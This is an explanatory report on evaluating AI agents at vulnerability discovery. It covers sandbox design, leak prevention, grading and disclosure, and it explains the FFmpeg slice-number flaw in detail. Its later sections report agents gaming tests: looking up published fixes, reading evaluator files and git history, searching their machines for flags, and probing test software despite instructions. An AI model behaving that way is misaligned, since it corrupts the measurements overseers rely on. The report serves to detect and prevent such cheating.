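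Anthropic has used both designs in Cowork. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The company then moved the scaffold out and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controlled what the code could reach. The same reasoning applies to a test, but an evaluator measuring the finished product's performance has to keep the scaffold where it sits in the product.

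### Proprietary code

Whichever design the evaluator uses, each file the agent opens becomes part of the next request to the model. The AI company therefore receives the code even though the test machine is offline, which matters if the program is proprietary rather than open-source.

To reduce the exposure, evaluators using Inspect can stop OpenAI from storing the conversation in most tests. The agent does not control this setting. OpenAI still receives the code, because it needs the code to run the model. Anthropic advises removing passwords and access keys from a code folder before an agent sees it, even if the agent can only read the folder.

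To keep the code in-house, the owner has to run the model in-house too. AISI's Engineering Playbook covers hosting the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and keeping an audit record of calls to outside companies. Running the model in-house limits the owner to testing open-weight models. GLM-5.3's result on CyberGym makes this less limiting than it was, but most of the other leading scores belong to models that only their makers can host.

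### Software packages

Few programs can be built from their own source code alone. A C library might need a compiler, a build tool and several other libraries, and if its build script tries to download any of them, the build will fail on a machine with no network.

One solution is a live package mirror, which lets the agent install whatever it finds it needs, as a human researcher would, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict every tool. But a mirror that fetches packages on demand has its own internet connection, which the agent could use to get out of the isolated environment. GitLab (2026) and OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* both point out that this kind of component is what failed at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenHands recommends copying only the necessary packages into a private registry. A mirror can also spoil the measurement if it offers a newer version of the library under test with the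 flaw already fixed.

The alternative is to freeze the software in advance. Lee and Brumley do this at each level of ExploitBench. They identify the base image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, because a name such as "python:3.12-bookworm" can refer to a different image after an update. The Debian packages come from an archive snapshot of a fixed date. V8's source code, build tools and listed dependencies also stay as they were on the date of the original experiment.

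Lee and Brumley did this because changing dependencies had made earlier collections, including CyberGym, hard to rebuild faithfully. After an update, a flaw may appear differently or an exploit may stop working, so scores from different months would not be comparable. Freezing suits benchmarks of known flaws particularly well because each flaw has to be present every time.

One drawback is that the agent has only the tools that the evaluator thought of. Le and colleagues mention tests in which the agent can't install what a legitimate build needs, and so scores badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. Frozen software also gets no security fixes. That is acceptable for the program under test, but the host, Docker and the virtual machine monitor must stay up to date. Inspect checks that the installed version of Docker has the features it needs, but not that it has the latest security updates.

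The images must be on an air-gapped machine before the test begins. Inspect has an option that skips building and checks that every image is present, so a missing one stops the run at the start. Some installations of Inspect also download helper programs the first time they need them, and AISI tells users to download those while the machine is online.

### Keeping the answers away from the agent

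An evaluator who tests models on known flaws has the answers on file, usually the official fix and its tests. Le and colleagues showed how easily an agent can find these answers while they were studying how well models repair 112 old software flaws from 84 projects. In an early version of their setup, the agent ran as root, the Linux administrator account, and its instructions were in the same folder as the evaluator's files.

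They later recreated this setup with a flaw in the programming language PHP. The agent's first six actions all involved that folder. It opened a configuration file that gave the location of the official fix and then made the same changes, which no network setting would have prevented.

In their corrected setup, the recipe for each container image downloads the project at the vulnerable version, deletes its change history and starts a new one with a single entry. Before the agent starts, a script copies only the permitted files into a separate folder. Only the evaluator's container has the full set of files, and the agent works from an ordinary user account.

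Separating the files matters more than the type of account. Le and colleagues point out that the agent needed only permission to read the folder, not administrator rights, to find the fix. AISI also warns that a capable model may become root inside its container. An ordinary account helps against accidents and casual snooping, but the only safe place for the answers is outside the agent's machine. METR suggests putting hidden tests in a second container with no network, where the controlling program can reach them but the agent can't.

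Agents in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench need to modify and rebuild the program while they study it. ExploitBench gives them a copy of the source code to change as they like, then grades their exploits on separate builds that they can't alter. The agent and the grader share one container image, which makes the benchmark easy to use with any company's tools. But the grader's safety depends on file permissions inside the container, which would not stop an agent that had gained root access.

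### An example configuration

Suppose the invented photo viewer uses a separate open-source C library to read photo files. An evaluator wants to know whether a strong model, with its safeguards off, can find a zero-day in the library.

The evaluator first builds an image on a computer with internet access, starting from a Debian base fixed by its digest. The evaluator installs a compiler, a debugger, a fuzzer and the one compression library the photo library needs, all from an archive snapshot of a single date. The evaluator downloads the photo library's source code, deletes its change history and compiles it twice, once normally and once with a sanitizer. A library doesn't run by itself, so the evaluator adds a small program that opens one photo file and exits.

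The image includes a note with the commands for building and testing the library. When Le and colleagues gave an agent this information, its repairs stopped the crash for 23 of 25 C and C++ flaws, up from 18 without it. Results for Go and Rust projects, which mostly build in a standard way, changed little. This evidence comes from one run of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, but without the note the test would partly measure how well the agent can work out a build system.

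Each attempt runs in its own small virtual machine with, say, four processors, 8 GB of memory and a 20 GB disk. gVisor might be enough for a weaker model with its safeguards on. The agent will probably start the small program many thousands of times, so the evaluator measures how quickly programs start in the virtual machine before setting a time limit.

The virtual machine has no network card. The scaffold runs outside it, stores the password for the model and sends in one command at a time. The agent has a command line and a tool for editing files, but the company's web search and code execution are turned off. The agent works from an ordinary account, in a folder with its own copy of the source code that it can change and recompile.

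A second virtual machine, also without a network card, holds untouched copies of both builds. When the agent submits a photo file, the controlling program copies it to this machine and opens it with each build. If the evaluator had chosen a known flaw, this machine would also hold the official fix and a patched build.

Before the model receives its instructions, a script in the agent's virtual machine tries to contact several outside addresses, and the test goes ahead only if every connection fails. When the agent finishes, the evaluator saves the logs and submitted files and deletes the machine. The next run starts from the same image, so nothing one agent leaves behind can affect another.

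For a proprietary library, the two virtual machines could stay as they are. The owner would have to choose between letting an AI company receive the code and connecting the scaffold to an open-weight model on the owner's servers.

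## Running the search and confirming the findings

Once the machine is built and isolated, the evaluator can start the agents. Anthropic's April 2026 procedure is useful to follow because Carlini and colleagues describe each step. The agents found almost all of the reported flaws without human help after the first prompt.

### Dividing up the program

Agents given the same program and instruction tend to find the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues therefore told each agent to focus on a different file, so they could run many agents at once without collecting hundreds of reports of the same bug.

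Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. The agents then started with the highest-rated files and worked down the list. A file that only defines constants gets a 1 because nothing in it could go wrong. A file that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' logins gets a 5. FFmpeg's H.264 decoder belongs near the top because it processes video files made by strangers.

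The ranking saves money, but it steers the search towards code that looks dangerous. If the budget runs out early, no agent will have started from the files at the bottom.

Each agent then reads, guesses and tests as described at the start. To check a guess, it can add lines that print the program's internal values, or step through the program with a debugger. If it finds a bug, its report includes instructions for reproducing it.

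Finally, a fresh copy of Mythos Preview receives the report and a request to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". This step filters out bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody. The new copy starts without the first agent's reasoning, so it may notice a bad assumption. But both agents are the same model and could easily miss the same problems.

Running more than one model also widens a search. On the 104 SpiderMonkey flaws in SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 46 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29. Only 20 of these overlapped, so together the models solved 55. They also worked differently on V8, where GPT-5.5 submitted 100 candidate proofs of concept, usually one per flaw once the evidence looked good, while Opus 4.6 submitted 927. An evaluator measuring one model doesn't need the other, but a maintainer who wants to find as many flaws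 as possible should run both.

### How the FFmpeg flaw stayed hidden

The H.264 decoder smooths the edges between neighbouring blocks of the picture. To do this, it sometimes has to read the neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. To check this, it compares the current slice's number, which comes from a counter, with the neighbour's slice number, which comes from the table described earlier.

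The trouble arises because the counter has 32 bits, while each entry in the table has only 16. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg marks every position as empty by setting every bit in the table to 1. That pattern normally means −1, which no slice can have as its number. But the table's entries can't be negative, so here it means 65,535, the highest value they can hold, and the counter can reach that number too.

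Each half of the mistake looks reasonable by itself, since filling a table with ones is standard in C and so is numbering slices with an ordinary counter. Carlini and colleagues trace the marker to 2003, when FFmpeg added H.264 support. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Someone reviewing that change might have had no reason to check a marker from 2003.

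Random testing had little chance of exposing the problem. Many fuzzers keep and further alter an input if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs didn't reach. That doesn't guide the fuzzer toward this problem, because the decoder runs the same lines of code for low and high slice numbers.

An agent can find the limit by reading the code instead of reaching it by accident. It can compare the sizes of the two numbers, notice that nothing restricts the counter, and consider what happens if the counter reaches the limit. It still has to run the program, because another check might reject the video first, though none did in this case.

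The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found other flaws in the code for H.264 and two newer video formats, H.265 and AV1. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of the flaws.

### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

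The run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, that price makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody could have known beforehand which of the 1,000 runs would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw includes the other 999 runs.

If each run costs $20 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding this flaw, finding it once would take 1,000 runs on average, or $20,000. But 1,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. The true cost could be several times higher or lower, because one success is weak evidence for the one-in-a-thousand figure and runs that start from different files don't all have the same chance of finding the flaw.

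But $20,000 is too high for the average cost of a finding, because the same runs produced other findings too. If there were 40 in total, the average cost was at most $500. An attacker who needs one way to crash OpenBSD cares more about the $20,000, and a maintainer who wants to clean up the code cares more about the average. Neither figure includes the wages of the people who check the reports.

Failed runs can also cost more than successful ones. In SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5's failures used more than twice as much text as its successes, since a successful agent can stop early. Lee and colleagues estimated that each solved task cost $19.23 with GPT-5.5 and $71.58 with Opus 4.6. The open-weight model GLM-5 was among the cheapest per attempt, but it solved so few of the V8 tasks that each success cost over $450. All these agents were told that their target contained a flaw of a given type, so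 a search for zero-days would probably cost more per success.

### Confirming a flaw automatically

A model can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a search with a thousand runs produces more reports than a small team can easily read. For memory flaws, the evaluator can use AddressSanitizer for the first check. Compiling a program with it adds a check to nearly every memory read and write. AddressSanitizer keeps a map of the memory the program may use, leaves forbidden gaps around each block, and holds freed blocks for a while before the program can reuse them. If the program touches a gap or a held block, AddressSanitizer reports an error.

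The agent's explanation then matters much less, because the proof of concept either sets off the detector or doesn't. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives in FFmpeg, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox.

AddressSanitizer misses some memory errors. A stray write can jump over the gap it leaves between blocks of memory and land in another block that the program is allowed to use. AddressSanitizer also can't show that an attacker could reach a flaw when the program is run normally, or would gain anything by doing so.

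Its main limitation is that many vulnerabilities, like the one in Lunary, don't involve memory errors. For example, Anthropic (2026) lists a flaw on its public disclosure dashboard that let an outsider bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and gain administrator permissions. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity.

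A memory-error detector can miss many vulnerabilities, even in a program written in C, which is not memory-safe. One example is curl, a C program that transfers data over the internet. Stenberg, who leads the project, reported in November in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities its maintainers had confirmed in 2026 came from mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. An evaluator who accepted only AddressSanitizer reports would probably have missed most of the other 67. A high score on a memory-flaw benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how well a model finds faulty login checks.

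### From crashes to severity

Anthropic also grades how much an agent can do with a crash, on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over which instructions the program runs next. Its regular internal test uses about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. These have roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data gets into a program, and each model gets one run per entry point.

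Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs.

Ten successes in about 7,000 runs is a rate of about one in 700. A count of crashes alone would have shown that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier models, but not that it could do something they never managed. The scale grades only what the agent demonstrates, so an agent that finds a serious flaw but produces only a simple crash gets tier 1. The test used a single run at each entry point, so it is also weak evidence of what a patient attacker could achieve.

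### Crediting the right flaw

When the test uses known flaws, the grader also has to decide whether the agent triggered the intended one, because accepting any crash can inflate the score. On V8, GPT-5.5 crashed the program on 58 tasks, but Lee and colleagues traced only 49 of those crashes to the target flaw. For Opus 4.6 the numbers were 42 and 23, so accepting any crash would have helped the weaker agent more.

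CyberGym's stricter rule, which requires an input to crash the old version but not the patched one, sometimes rejects correct proofs of concept. This happens when the official patch leaves a related flaw in place, so that a correct proof of concept crashes the patched version too. When Lee and colleagues applied a strict form of this rule to their own results, it rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions.

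They ran each proof of concept on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and had a language model judge the evidence. They then compared its verdicts with their own manual review. Of the solutions the model accepted, 99.1% were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of all correct solutions. All its mistakes were on Linux, where the crash reports were harder to interpret.

Running the latest version also helped because a crash there may come from a flaw that nobody has fixed. The tests revealed two zero-days in V8 this way, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of them.

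### Administrator rights

The machine's settings can inflate a score even if the grader identifies every crash correctly. A Linux kernel flaw is most worrying when an ordinary user can trigger it, because that user might be able to take over the machine. A proof of concept that works only from the administrator account shows much less, since an administrator already controls the machine.

An ordinary user can reach 98 of the 137 Linux flaws in SEC-bench Pro. In an earlier round of tests, the grader ran every proof of concept as an administrator. When Lee and colleagues reran the successful ones from an ordinary account, 49 of GPT-5.5's 73 and 43 of GPT-5.4's 46 failed.

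| Results on the 98 flaws an ordinary user can reach | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Credited when run as administrator | 73 | 46 |
| Of those, still working from an ordinary account | 24 | 3 |
| Solved in new tests that required an ordinary account | 78 | 48 |

The setting had tripled GPT-5.5's score and multiplied GPT-5.4's by about fifteen. It had also made the gap between the two models look much smaller than on the stricter measure.

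In the last row, the test required an ordinary account, and both models did slightly better than they had as administrator. So they could do the harder task, but the first test hadn't required it. Lee and colleagues had also revised the grading by then, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

Even the new scores depend on a Linux setting. For GPT-5.5, 68 of the 78 successful proofs of concept used a feature that gives an ordinary user administrator-like powers inside an isolated space. Some Linux systems restrict that feature, and many of these proofs of concept would probably fail there. Evaluators should therefore publish such settings with the score.

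### Human review

Automatic checks can't determine how serious a flaw is for a program's users. For its April results, Anthropic hired security experts to review the model's reports. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed, and were within one level in 98%.

The 89% is the more informative figure because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists only four severity levels: critical, high, medium and low. If the model rates a flaw "high", any expert rating except "low" is within one level.

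A larger review showed that the 89% agreement in the smaller sample was too optimistic a guide to the model's top ratings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results from May for the programme in which the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search important software. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws.

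By 2 November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94.2% as valid. The valid findings include flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so 94.2% is not the share that were new and worth fixing. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, questions how the rate could rise while Anthropic was marking 1,654 findings as duplicates. Anthropic's definition partly explains this, because a duplicate still counts as a true positive.

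Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a scan in which most of the reported vulnerabilities turned out to be ordinary bugs. The curl maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans a project on its own machines and sends the results. In November they received 45 vulnerability reports, 44 of which Anthropic's own analysis rated low. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last report proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

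Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's own rates. Only 11% identified what curl considers a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. Curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity flaws, which explains some of the difference. Even so, evaluators who report a number of vulnerabilities should say who classified them as such.

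### What leaves the machine

After a successful search, the evaluator copies the bug report, the proof of concept, and sometimes a suggested patch out of the isolated environment. If the bug is a zero-day in real software, these files could help an attacker until the maintainers release a fix, so the evaluator has to keep them private and send them to the maintainers.

Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic usually has one of six outside security firms reproduce it and reassess its severity. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists, and after that a detailed report goes to the maintainers. This process takes far longer than the search. As of 2 November, the Claude models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws, and the firms had reviewed about one in six. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 that the maintainers had patched.

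According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked" on human validation. It has increasingly sent findings straight to maintainers without the independent check, often because they asked for everything at once. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out this way. The maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, then have to sort the findings themselves. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down so they had time to write patches.

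Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company intends to report and disclose these flaws. Anthropic labels reports that come from AI, includes a candidate patch when it has one, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. For flaws reported before 1 January 2027, maintainers have 90 days before Anthropic publishes details. For later reports, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days if the flaw is of critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out. It generally withholds the full technical details for 30 days after the patch so that users have time to install it.

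The shorter deadline will put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. Keeping a flaw secret for a long time also has risks, because others may find it in the meantime. Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, someone else with a capable model would probably have found and reported the same problems. OpenAI, by contrast, sets no deadline by default, which is easier on maintainers but gives users no date by which they will learn of an unfixed flaw.

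## Ruling out answers that were looked up or remembered

A grader can check that a proof of concept works, but that doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. Suppose the invented photo viewer has a known flaw and its developers have published the fix. An agent with internet access could download the fix. On an offline machine, it might find the fix in the project's change history. Or the model may remember the fix from training. In each case, the agent submits a photo file that crashes the old version but not the patched one, and gets full marks.

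Disconnecting the machine from the internet only prevents the model from downloading answers. The evaluator has to remove any answers left on the machine separately, and no setting on the machine changes what the model remembers.

### Answers on the internet

CAISI measured look-ups by reviewing transcripts of tests it had already run. Its Cybench figure, at least 0.3% of logs, comes from the four cases described at the start, which implies roughly 1,300 logs in total. CAISI also checked SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair old bugs in open-source software, and found successful look-ups in at least 0.1% of logs. It had left internet access on so that agents could install the packages they needed. OpenAI's o3 used this access to get a newer version of the library it was repairing that already had the fix. This succeeded in two of o3's 498 runs, or 0.4%. The overall rate is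 lower because the other models in the count had no such cases.

These runs didn't always break a stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI hadn't told the models not to look up Cybench answers. It still counts the look-ups as cheating because they spoil the measurement whether or not the model disobeyed an instruction.

An agent can quickly find a published fix. Le and colleagues gave Claude Code a bug in xz, a compression package for the programming language Go, and left the product's web tools on, which is the default. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the official patch. Its own fix then passed the crash test and the developers' test, and its final message cited the page it had used. Turning off the web tools would not have been enough, because an agent with a command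 line can download the same page directly.

Lee and colleagues report results for the Linux tasks in SEC-bench Pro with and without internet access. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 tasks with access and 106 without it, while GPT-5.4 solved 105 and 72. These differences can't be used to estimate the effect of looking up answers, because Lee and colleagues also changed the grading and the account privileges between the two rounds, and they warn that the scores are not a matched comparison. But transcripts of the runs with internet access do show agents looking up answers. In one run the agent opened the exact change that fixed the flaw, and in another it downloaded the patch. In a third, GPT-5.4 downloaded the original program that triggers the flaw, which is what the task had asked it to write.

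A study called CTFusion comes closer to a direct comparison. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this study, adding web search to an agent raised its capture-the-flag score from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the submitted flags came from published solutions. Agents can also use search legitimately, such as to read documentation, so looking up answers may explain only part of the increase.

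CAISI's *Background* mentions a similar result from the testing company Scale AI, which caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. Many of the benchmarks were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and blocking the site lowered performance by about 15%. CAISI doesn't say what the 15% is a percentage of, so it can't be compared with the other figures.

### Why the reported rates differ

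Later audits of Cybench found much more cheating than CAISI did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit called Meerkat that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs and traced it to four models.

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company dreadnode then ran their own experiment. They gave 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with tools for searching and reading the web and no instruction against cheating. Of the 210 successful runs, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, meaning that the agent looked for published solutions online or searched its own machine for the flag or the evaluator's files.

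In July 2026, AISI measured cheating more broadly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules, which includes searching for solutions, attacking a system that isn't the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

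| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Runs solved by looking up the answer | All runs | At least 0.3% |
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Runs solved by looking up newer code | All runs | At least 0.1% |
| Meerkat, Cybench | Successful runs that involved cheating | All successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Successful runs with any sign of cheating | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |
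| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Runs with any attempt to cheat, successful or not | 506 runs | 33.0% |
| AISI, its own cyber tasks | Runs with any attempt to break the rules | 475 runs for GPT-5.4 | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model |

Part of the gap arises because CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, while the 3.4% and 37.1% are shares of successful runs only. The 78 cheated successes are 15.4% of all 506 runs, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

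The audits also used different criteria for counting a success as cheated. CAISI counted a run only if the look-up produced the answer. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any successful run that showed a sign of cheating, so their 78 would include a run in which an agent searched for a write-up, found nothing useful and then solved the task honestly. Their agents also used newer models and had dedicated web tools, whereas CAISI's had to reach the internet through the command line or Python.

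Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that another reason may be that other evaluators already tell models not to cheat. This can't explain the gap with CAISI, whose Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up answers.

AISI's rates count attempts to cheat. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results, because staff review the transcripts by hand. A model can therefore try to cheat in a tenth of its runs without gaining any points. AISI also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how each company trains its models.

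### What telling the model not to cheat achieves

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated their experiment with two sets of instructions. The mild set told the models to solve each task legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe set listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of runs in which a model tried to cheat fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with the mild set and to 8.5% with the severe set.

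Even with the severe version, eight models had successes that involved cheating. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards searching the agent's own machine, which cutting off internet access doesn't prevent.

In the same experiment, simply subtracting the cheated runs would have badly understated Claude Opus 4.8's ability. Without any instruction, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only eight of those runs were clean. With the mild instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks it had first cheated on. Across all the models, clean successes rose from 132 to 174, even though the second figure leaves out one model whose run failed. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the change may be chance. But evaluators would do better to repeat a cheated task offline than to count it as a failure.

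### Answers left on the machine

Most open-source projects record their changes with a tool called Git. If an evaluator copies the project and switches it to an old version, the later versions usually stay in the copy, including the one with the fix. The agent can then read the answer with a single command, without network access.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the change history. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its real score was about 61%.

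The SWE-bench team removes later versions from its Python tasks in several steps. It deletes the link to the online original and the tags that mark later releases, clears Git's local record of the commits that branches have pointed to, and then deletes any data that is no longer referenced. Le and colleagues instead delete the whole history and start a new one, which leaves less room for mistakes.

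Even a history that stops at the vulnerable version can reveal the fix. Le and colleagues tested this with bluemonday, a Go package that strips dangerous code out of web pages, and deliberately kept its full history. The bug description identified the flaw as the return of an earlier problem and included the earlier report's number. The agent searched the history for that number and found the old fix, which made the same kind of change the new flaw needed. It followed the old fix almost line for line and passed both tests. Cutting off the later history would not have hidden the old fix, because it came before the flaw.

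Whether this should count as cheating is debatable. Le and colleagues point out that a developer given the same task would do what the agent did. Attackers can also read a public project's history. The evaluator should leave the older history on the machine when testing how well an agent works in a real project, and remove it when testing whether the model can work out a repair from the code alone.

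Other leaks come from the evaluator's own files. In the PHP case, an agent found the official fix in a folder it shared with the evaluator. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left within their reach. Le and colleagues estimate that this type of misconfiguration affected about 5% of cases in a full run of their 112 bugs. Their detailed accounts are of single cases, which show that a leak can happen but not how much it would change a benchmark's average score.

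Many benchmarks do not prevent such leaks. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used to study vulnerability repair. Six kept the full change history. PatchAgent deleted the history from one copy of the code but not from the copy the agent reads. None of the 13 enforced network isolation, although some predate AI agents and three are datasets with nothing to run.

### Answers in the model's memory

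A model learns from its training data by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anything it has memorised is stored in those weights, and it can't run without them, so putting the system behind an air gap doesn't remove what the model has memorised.

CAISI treats remembering answers from training as a separate problem from solution contamination, in which a model finds the answers during the test. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model can't remember the answers to a competition held after its training, but it can still look them up if it has internet access.

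Remembered answers are also harder to detect, because the model doesn't have to open a file or visit a website. Sometimes a model reveals that it is remembering, as Mythos Preview did when it referred to published walkthroughs of old Linux flaws. Milner and colleagues looked for such signs in 1,435 capture-the-flag attempts by six models. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning instead of in the output of a command. Human reviewers found that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled nine from training.

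The count of nine is small, but it includes only the most obvious form of memorisation, in which the model produces the flag itself. A model may instead remember which function was faulty or which method solved the challenge, then carry out the attack and read the flag from the target. Milner and colleagues' method would count that as a genuine solution. The evaluator would learn that the model can carry out an attack, but very little about whether it can find the flaw.

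When the task is to repair a flaw, an evaluator can look for memorisation by comparing the agent's patch with the official one. Le and colleagues ran each patch against the tests the developers added with their own fix. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. If the model had mostly been reciting official fixes, the two figures should have been closer. The gap is evidence against wholesale copying, but the model could still have remembered where the flaw was and written a poor patch of its own.

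### Using flaws the model hasn't seen

An evaluator can reduce the role of memory by choosing flaws whose first public trace appeared after the model's training data ends. That trace may be earlier than the official announcement. For example, a project might publish a fix in its source code in March and announce the vulnerability in May. Training data that ends in April could include the fix.

Models often score lower on newer material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on V8 flaws from the summer of 2026. Milner and colleagues cite a result from CTFusion, where agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an older, reused collection and 6.3% of those in live competitions. Memorisation may explain some of both gaps, but the newer tasks may also have been harder. The ExploitBench result is especially difficult to interpret because that benchmark gives the agent the patch, so remembering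 the flaw itself would help less than remembering a published exploit.

This remedy is temporary, because the next model's training data will include the flaws that were new to the last one. Lee and colleagues therefore designed SEC-bench Pro to keep growing without a person having to prepare every flaw. Coding agents rebuild the vulnerable program from each newly published report, and automatic checks confirm that the original proof of concept crashes it and that the fix stops the crash.

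The evaluator can also plant a new flaw, for example by deleting the length check from the photo library. No website or training set describes that flaw, and the evaluator knows exactly what the right answer is. But the model may have read the original library many times in training, so it could notice that a familiar line is missing without understanding why the line matters. To make this less likely, the evaluator could plant the flaw in code that has never been public, or rewrite the surrounding function. An artificial flaw may also be easier or harder to find than the mistakes programmers make.

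Planted flaws keep their value only while they stay secret, which for capture-the-flag tasks means until contestants post write-ups.

### Whether a zero-day must be a real discovery

Anthropic argues that a zero-day found by a model must be a real discovery, since the flaw can't have been in the training data.

The argument depends on the flaw being unknown. Besides the two V8 zero-days, the SEC-bench Pro tests turned up a seemingly new flaw in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. If an earlier report is private, the model can't have learned of the flaw from it, so the discovery is still the model's own. If the report was public before the training data ended, the model may have remembered it. An evaluator should check for earlier public reports before calling a finding a zero-day.

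A close variant of a known flaw is a harder case. Suppose the photo viewer's developers fixed the missing length check for the photographer's name years ago, and the model read the fix in training. Nobody has noticed that the viewer makes the same mistake with the camera's name. If the model remembers the old fix, it could search the code for other names that the viewer copies without checking their length. It would find a true zero-day, but it would have taken the idea from the old fix.

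Anthropic's claim holds here in a narrow sense, because the model couldn't have copied a report of the camera flaw. The finding is also as useful to the maintainers as any other, and human researchers often search for variants in this way. But it doesn't show that the model could recognise a mistake unlike any it had seen. The bluemonday case suggests how much an old fix can reveal, although in that case the agent read the fix on the machine and its task was to repair a flaw, not find one.

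Evaluators can make a claim of discovery more precise by searching earlier fixes in the project and in similar projects for the same mistake. They could then report how many of the zero-days have a close precedent. This would separate findings that memory could easily explain from those that needed more original work, though it wouldn't prove what the model remembered.

### Keeping the answers secret and the internet on

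Some tasks make little sense without internet access. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell if a known flaw in a software package affects a larger project that uses the package. The agent gets the project's code and the flaw's official identifier, and has to look up everything else, as a security analyst would.

Shi and colleagues allow web access because the answers were never online. The agent can read about the flaw, but it can't look up whether this particular project is affected. Five people with experience in software engineering and security wrote the answers by hand for 75 cases, at about half an hour per case. Shi and colleagues also delete the change history and keep the answers outside the agent's container.

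The cases come from public discussions of proposed updates, which could contain hints. The reported checks found no meaningful evidence that the discussions revealed the answers or that the models had memorised them. Because 70.7% of the projects are unaffected, an agent could do fairly well by always giving that answer, so it also has to choose the correct reason. GPT-5.5 was right about whether the project was affected in 89.3% of cases and about the reason in 78.2%.

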